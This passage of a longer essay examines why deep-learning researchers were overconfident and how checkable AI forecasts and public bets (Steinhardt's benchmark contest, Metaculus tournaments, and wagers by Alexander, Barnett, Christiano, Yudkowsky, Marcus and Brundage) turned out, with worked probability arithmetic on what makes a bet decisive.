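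Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that every field has selfish reasons to promote itself, but thought that many deep-learning researchers believed their own exaggerations. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (2022), they looked for the causes in the field's culture and history.

The first influence was what they called the field's central dogma, that a new problem needs only new training examples. Researchers who believe this have little reason to ask whether recognising a face differs from predicting who will commit a crime. The second was the memory of being treated unfairly. Neural-network researchers had been told for decades that their methods would fail, and had then proved many of the doubters wrong. When a criminologist told them crime was hard to predict, they assumed the criminologist was another uninformed doubter.

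They also thought the field undervalued people who knew the work it wanted to automate. They compared saying that AI would make a profession obsolete to the inventor of the typewriter announcing the end of writers. Developers, in their view, had learned their habits from advertising and product recommendations, where mistakes do almost no harm, and had little experience of the years of work between a good prototype and a product that is safe to use.

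This explains some of the failed predictions well, including Hinton's advice about radiologists and the missed dates for driverless cars. It is weaker as a general account of the field, because Kapoor and Narayanan did not measure how many researchers were overconfident. The surveys from the same year suggest that the typical researcher was not, at least about scaling or AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote that discussion of AGI had "lost touch with reality" and declined to argue with its claims, so they explained why people held a belief without giving evidence that it was false. Someone could explain scepticism in the same way, for instance as the habit of people who had lived through an AI winter.

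Publicity may have distorted opinion more than money or old grudges. Companies announced each larger model with its best outputs, and critics replied with its worst, so a researcher who followed the field on Twitter mostly saw the extremes. This exposure is consistent with the wrong guesses in the NLP survey, though nobody tested whether heavy Twitter users guessed worse.

Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims but presents them as a threat, which can help the seller. Suppose a company says its software can identify the best job applicants from a short video, and a critic warns that employers will soon see into applicants' minds. Showing that the software chooses no better than chance would be more damaging to the company and might be easier.

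Vinsel's idea doesn't explain all fear of AI. In the NLP survey, 36% thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This fear did tend to go with belief in rapid progress, as his idea would suggest. But Michael and colleagues also found a smaller cluster of opinion, which they called "deep learning pessimism", in which fear of catastrophe went with a low opinion of the field's research. People with those views were hardly repeating a sales pitch. Women (46%) and respondents from under-represented minorities (53%) were more likely to find such a catastrophe plausible, and the team suggested that the harm AI systems had already done to these groups might be one reason. Systems can be dangerous without being powerful. Michigan's MIDAS program, for example, ruined people's finances because officials relied on it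 and it did not work.

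## Forecasts and bets that could be checked

In 2021 and 2022, some people made predictions about AI that others could check within a few years, and several of them bet money on the outcome. Most of the dates that researchers gave for human-level AI are still in the future, so nobody can check those yet.

### A contest with four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose group had helped create MATH and MMLU, set up a contest to predict AI progress on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. They predicted the best score any system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by the end of June 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prize money. The forecasters gave probabilities for a range of scores, so Steinhardt could check whether a result only differed from their best guess or fell outside the range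 they had thought likely.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Recognising pictures altered to fool the system | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were both far above what the forecasters had thought likely. Only the result on the last benchmark, a test of robustness, fell short of the forecast. That fits the sceptics' view that systems were gaining abilities faster than they were becoming reliable, but one modest shortfall is weak evidence.

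The forecasters expected a score of 52% on MATH by 2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly high in 2021. When his group released the test, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were far too hard for any model. He concluded that the typical researcher would have done even worse than the forecasters. That is plausible, but he couldn't check because nobody had recorded researchers' predictions.

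Hypermind's software was partly to blame, since it limited how wide a range a forecaster could enter. One forecaster thought that without the limit, his range might have included the MMLU result but almost certainly not the MATH result. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast. Its forecasters faced no such limit, but they gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would be above 50.3% by 2026.

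The forecast for MATH also missed by so much partly because of luck. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. Had the deadline been a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Their forecast for 2025 is a fairer test of what they believed, and Minerva almost reached that forecast three years early.

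Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023, along with his reasoning. The best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. He had given a 41% chance of a lower MATH score and a 66% chance of a lower MMLU score, so both results were well inside his range. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better.

Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH this time but missed MMLU badly again, with a middle estimate of 72.5%. A little arithmetic would have helped them. Chinchilla held the MMLU record at 67.5%, but Minerva was much better at the 19 science and mathematics subjects out of 57, scoring about 75% where Chinchilla scored 54.9%. A single model that combined their strengths would gain

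$$\frac{19}{57} \times (75 - 54.9) \approx 6.7 \text{ points}$$

and score about 74.2%. The forecasters' middle estimate was therefore lower than the score that two existing models could already have reached between them.

Steinhardt had published his reasoning, so he could also check whether it was correct. He had correctly expected larger models to account for most of the gain on MMLU, but on MATH he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. Two questions are too few to establish anyone's forecasting skill, but his results suggest that people could have forecast these scores reasonably well by looking closely at where the next improvements would come from.

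### Whether forecasters were too cautious in general

A larger tournament had more mixed results. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. For each question $i$, he calculated

$$u_i = F_i(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is what happened and $F_i(x_i)$ is the probability that the Metaculus crowd had given to anything lower. If forecasters expect too little progress, most values of $u_i$ will be close to 1. If they expect too much, most will be close to 0. Without a bias, the values spread out evenly, and across all 69 questions they did.

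The crowd underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though that error could be due to chance.

Prieto was wary of reading this as a sign that models advanced quickly on tests while their effects on the world lagged behind. One of the computing measures covered supercomputers used mostly for scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared or very soon afterwards. The crowd wasn't very accurate either. It beat a uniform forecast, which treats every possible value as equally likely, on only about 70% of the questions.

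The bias on benchmarks showed up again in a tournament that began in June 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions on AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear war that had answers by mid-2025. The 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on questions of all kinds. The two groups were equally accurate overall. But Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. At first, the superforecasters were 95% sure that no system would score above 55% on MATH in 2024, though Minerva had already scored 50.3%.

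Guessing high every time would not have been a safe correction. By 2025, some forecasters had noticed that scores tend to shoot up once they start to climb, and they expected the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, to be close to 90% at the end of the year. It was about 80%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

### Alexander's five pictures

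In June 2022, Scott Alexander wrote that he expected DALL-E 2's trouble with combining objects to go away within months. A reader called Vitor objected that really solving the problem would take something close to general intelligence, and the two bet $100 on it.

Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, they would give the best image generator they could get access to five captions and have it make ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three captions, one or more of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. Gwern, the essayist who had argued for the scaling hypothesis, would settle any disagreement. The captions asked for:

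- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth;
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat;
- a child riding through a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail;
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick;
- a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, as pixel art.

Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022) that he had won. He had replaced the people with robots because Google's new generator, Imagen, did not draw people. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct.

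Alexander's readers protested, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate AI output, had ten raters judge each picture. Only the cat clearly passed. The raters were evenly split on whether the llama had a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. The company also asked people to guess the captions from the pictures alone, which is a good check because people who already know a caption tend to see what it describes. Nobody guessed a farmer or a cathedral. Alexander agreed to wait out the full three years.

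| Date | Generator | Captions passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, then 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI's raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, but he counted the basketball as red only after allowing for the yellow tint over the whole picture.

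The terms were much easier to meet than they sound. Suppose a generator gets any one picture right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in ten is

$$1 - (1-p)^{10}$$

which is 65% when $p$ is only 10%. A generator like that would pass at least three of the five captions about 77% of the time, so it would probably win the bet while getting nine pictures out of ten wrong. GPT-4o did much better than the terms required, because it got all five right on its first try. A system that is right half the time would do that only about 3% of the time.

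Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted the result but denied that it showed mastery of composition. The captions had been public for three years, so they or pictures made for them could have been in the training data. In a few minutes he found new requests that GPT-4o failed. One asked for five characters on a stage, including a dog with five legs, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. All four attempts had errors. Alexander had also found a failure when he asked for a fox with a basketball, a newspaper and a raven, among other things.

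Marcus is right that five old captions can't establish a general ability. But he also reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a new scene he had made up, in which a scientist at a nightclub balanced a red basketball on a blue frisbee, so memorisation doesn't explain everything it could do. His evidence and Alexander's both fit a system that handles three or four relations well but makes mistakes when there are many more. That is a real limit, but GPT-4o was still a large improvement on DALL-E 2, which usually failed with two or three.

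### A bet on seven milestones

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years at more than 30%. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this far too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that no more than one would happen before 2026.

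Two people took the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years early. He had not yet lost, but he had reviewed the milestones and found nearly all of them easier than he had thought. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every MMLU subject | Past gains already pointed to an average above 90% within a few years |
| A single training run on $1 billion of hardware, or of similar size in computation | The usual growth in computation would get there in time |
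| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Over 80% at the first attempt on hard programming problems from a test called APPS | A wrong program could pass the test's checks |
| A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than he had been told |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at nearly human speed | Still a sound prediction |
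| Tesla cars that make less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH. When he downloaded the problems, he found some so simple that an ordinary algebra program could solve them. He also noticed that the early record of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, and that nobody had given a larger model the same extra training. Researchers had not properly tested what the models of 2021 could do, so the jump to 50.3% made progress look more sudden than it was.

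The pair would have lost anyway, because two of the bet's conditions were met. OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on a sample of the MATH benchmark in 2024, and the Olympiad gold followed in July 2025. The conditions involving a robot and self-driving Teslas remained unmet for longer than those involving tests and mathematics, as would be suggested by Moravec's paradox, the observation that physical skills are often harder for machines than abstract reasoning.

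Barnett and Besiroglu meant the offer as a challenge to people who said AGI was close, but a refusal to bet would not have shown that those people were insincere. At even odds, the bet appealed only to someone who gave the milestones more than a 50% chance. In a second version, which ran until 2030, the other side would have to pay $3,000 if they lost and would get $1,000 if they won. That is worthwhile only if

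$$1000\,p > 3000\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > 75\%$$

Someone who put the danger at 30% could turn down both without contradiction. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so such a person should consider them much more likely than AGI itself. That was fair, but it also meant that the milestones could be reached without showing that AGI was near. Commenters also objected that money won by correctly predicting a catastrophe may be worth nothing to the winner.

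Barnett did change his mind, though less than some of his readers wanted. He now expected AGI in about 2025 instead of 2030 if it meant doing very well in college exams, and in 2047 instead of about 2070 if it meant radically changing how people live. He had written at the time of the offer that there was a huge gap between good benchmark results and a transformed economy, so losing was not going to persuade him that the transformation was a few years away.

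### Two probabilities for an Olympiad gold medal

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both worry that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but Christiano expects progress toward it to be smoother than Yudkowsky does. They looked for a nearer-term event they disagreed about and chose whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put his own estimate at 8% and Yudkowsky's at 16%.

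Both men thought it unlikely, so it makes little sense to ask which of them was "right". Christiano proposed to score them by how much probability each had given to what happened, measured in bits:

$$\text{if AI wins gold: } \log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \text{ bit to Yudkowsky}$$

$$\text{if it does not: } \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13 \text{ bits to Christiano}$$

One bit means that Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability Christiano had. Taken literally, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano backed away from this reading after a commenter objected that neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question, replying that the bet was between two people who had each thought for a few hours.

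The wording later caused a dispute, because Yudkowsky had talked about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had talked about a system built before the contest. In the comments on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders argued over whether a new model that solved the previous year's problems would count. Christiano said it would not. The question no longer mattered after the two golds of July 2025, and Christiano confirmed the result.

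A former Olympiad medallist had pointed out a different weakness in 2022. In some years, specialised software can solve several of the six problems mechanically. He thought a program built for such problems might have scored 35 out of 42 points in the 2015 contest without being able to attempt the hardest one. The systems of 2025 also scored 35, but they did not exploit this loophole, because they were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

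Christiano wrote down beforehand what he would conclude from a gold medal, so readers can hold him to it. Alexander and Vitor, by contrast, never agreed on what five correct pictures would imply about understanding. Christiano said a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt final leap in AI abilities from 30% to 50%. He added that he would raise them less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems. *Hurtling through 2026* notes that the models that won gold all failed on problem 6, so that condition applied.

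### The tasks Marcus chose

When Elon Musk said in 2022 that AGI would probably exist by 2029, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. Marcus listed five tasks in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider about AGI* and said that Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them in 2029. Vivek Wadhwa and others offered to match the stake, which grew to $500,000 within days (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*). A week after the offer, Musk had not replied.

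Marcus later offered a $10 million bet, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025*, after Musk guessed that AI would soon be smarter than any one human. Marcus would probably have won. The review *2025 in AI predictions* judged a similar prediction by Musk mostly false, though it noted that models' uneven abilities make the prediction hard to score.

He did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In December 2024 Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. On these terms Brundage needs to be at least

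$$\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000 + 2{,}000} \approx 91\%$$

sure of winning for the bet to be favourable, while Marcus needs only a 9% chance. They warn readers not to infer Marcus's real estimate from the odds. The money matters less than it seems, since both have promised to donate the same sums whoever wins, and the result decides only who picks the charity.

Neither deadline has passed, so the last column below gives the state of the evidence in December 2026 and not a ruling.

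| Task | Which offer | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including motives and jokes | Both | Undecided; vision is still the weak side of leading models |
| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond the literal text | Both | Undecided; text is their stronger side |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Both | Strong on length, doubtful on "bug-free" |
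| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Both | Probably within reach, given the Lean proofs of 2026 |
| Cook competently in any kitchen | Musk only | Open; Barnett's dishwashing robot was still missing when the test milestones fell |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Brundage only | Undecided |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Brundage only | Partial; one NetHack win in three tries, with the source code |
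| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Brundage only | Undecided |
| Write books of Pulitzer standard, with little or no human help | Brundage only | No clear success |
| Write screenplays of Oscar standard, with little or no human help | Brundage only | No clear success |
| Make a Nobel-standard discovery, with little or no human help | Brundage only | Arguable, after the mathematics of 2026 |

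Writing bug-free code may be the hardest task common to both offers. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from early 2026, discusses 19 programming tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, though with faults. Later models are better, but having no bugs is an extremely strict standard. If each line has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a bug, a program of 10,000 lines has only a 37% chance of being bug-free. Raising that to 90% would require an error rate of about one bug in 95,000 lines. Few human programmers would pass, so an AI's failure would be weak evidence that it had not reached human level.

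Evidence on the creative tasks is indirect. *Hurtling through 2026* used two AI models to grade predictions mid-year. Both rated it as pretty clear that AI couldn't yet turn a one-paragraph request into a ten-hour text game as good as one of the author's favourites. Like a novel, such a game needs a long, original and coherent story.

Brundage can fail only two tasks and still win. If he fails the books and the screenplays, he needs all the others, including the Nobel-standard discovery. The strongest candidate for that discovery is probably the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, since most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is more famous, but Alpöge guided it for months, so it would have trouble meeting the condition about human help. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, so the whole bet may well depend on how the judges interpret "Nobel-caliber".

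### The bet that nobody can score

Alexander and Marcus also exchanged probabilities on their real disagreement, whether AGI would need a fundamentally different approach. Alexander (2022) gave his confidence in each of five statements in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, and Marcus replied within days.

| Alexander's statement, in short | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model will be significantly better than the best of 2022, as Marcus himself will admit | 97% | Agreed |
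| Before 2030, one will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Called "deep-learning-based" too vague |
| The first AGI will descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Called "descendant" too vague |
| The same, and nobody will have had to build in symbolic systems of the kind Marcus wants | 66% | 80% that AGI will need symbol manipulation |
| The same, and without any paradigm shift at all | 40% | 90% that AGI will need a paradigm shift |

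The first statement has come true. The second has probably come true for text, since the best models in Google's test of easy questions outscored people on a single try, but their remaining errors can be embarrassing.

The last three have no deadline and can be checked only if people agree that AGI has arrived. They are also nested, which makes them easy to misread. Marcus subtracted 66% from 100% and concluded that Alexander gave symbol manipulation a 34% chance. But that 34% includes the 10% chance that AGI will not descend from GPT-3's methods at all. Alexander's forecasts imply a 24% chance (90% minus 66%) that AGI will be a descendant of GPT-3 with symbolic systems added.

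Marcus accepted the last two statements as bets, but he and Alexander could both claim to have won the one about symbols. Marcus gave an 80% chance that the first AGI would use symbol manipulation, while Alexander's statement ruled out only a shift centred on symbolic systems that people had deliberately added. Suppose the first AGI is a language model that writes programs and runs them on an ordinary interpreter. It would use symbol manipulation, as Marcus predicted, but Alexander could say that nobody had changed the approach, because the interpreter was an existing tool.

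"Paradigm shift" is even harder to define. Marcus considered defining it as anything beyond scaling up the network designs already in use in 2022. By that standard, reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning is a shift in how developers train a model, though the network can keep the same design. Many of today's agents also come close to meeting his other standard, a larger system in which a language model is just one component.

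Alexander's own test for the fifth statement was that the AGI's "brain" should not differ from the systems of 2022 much more than those differed from the systems of 2015. Researchers introduced the transformer, the network design that GPT-3 uses, in 2017, so his test leaves room for another change as important as that one. Many people would call such a change a paradigm shift, so the two men could agree on every technical detail of the AGI and still dispute who had won.

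Alexander has since become more specific about AGI. In Alexander (2026), *My AI Opinions*, he defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The dates and threshold make these forecasts easier to score, though someone will still have to decide what counts as doing a job.

### What would make a bet decisive

A bet can settle an argument only if the two sides expect different results. In the language of probability, a result changes the odds between two theories, $A$ and $B$, by the factor

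$$\frac{P(\text{result} \mid A)}{P(\text{result} \mid B)}$$

so a result that both theories predict changes nothing. Marcus had stayed out of the image bet because he thought developers could fix any particular set of published captions without solving the general problem. If he is right about that, his theory predicted GPT-4o's success about as well as Alexander's did, and the five pictures could not decide between them.

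A stronger version of the bet would use new captions, for example 200 written by a third person after the developer had finished training the model. The two sides could agree on the kinds of relation and the number of objects in the captions. Each side would state beforehand what share of the pictures it expected to match their captions, and what it would conclude if its forecast was wrong. Marcus's prediction that failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 needs a stated failure rate, because a patient tester can find failures in almost any system.

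The terms must also specify which tools a system may use. Shortly after Steinhardt's deadline in June 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could write and run code, almost 15 points above the result he had accepted. His rules excluded such results because a program can find some answers by trying a thousand possibilities. Excluding code makes sense in a test of mathematical reasoning, but it would be strange in a test of whether AI can do a mathematician's job. Marcus left a similar question open in 2024, when he added that a single system must do three of the five tasks in the Musk offer. He didn't say whether a language model that calls on other programs is one system or several.

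Alexander's early claim of victory shows why someone without a stake should judge a bet. Gwern was not neutral about scaling, but both sides had accepted him as judge in advance, and by 2025 the pictures were good enough that even Marcus agreed with the verdict. This approach won't work as well for deciding whether a screenplay is of Oscar standard. Marcus and Brundage plan to use a panel of judges with wide discretion, which is sensible but makes their bet partly about what the panel will think. The creator of Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a market on Marcus's predictions for 2029, plans to resolve it by "general consensus" and has decided not to bet in it because that standard is not well defined.

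Finally, the test has to measure how often a system succeeds, not just whether it can. Otherwise proponents and sceptics could cite different figures from the same forecast with equal justification. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on some easily checked software tasks that would take a person years. For a success rate of 90%, it forecast a limit more like hours or days.

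Marcus and Brundage's proof task comes closest to a proper test of reliability. An AI must convert the proofs from 20 papers in different areas of mathematics, and all 20 must succeed. Yet even this leaves some doubt, because a system that handles 86% of such papers would pass about one time in twenty:

$$0.86^{20} \approx 5\%$$

To rule out a success rate below 99% with the same confidence, the judges would need about 300 papers without a single failure.
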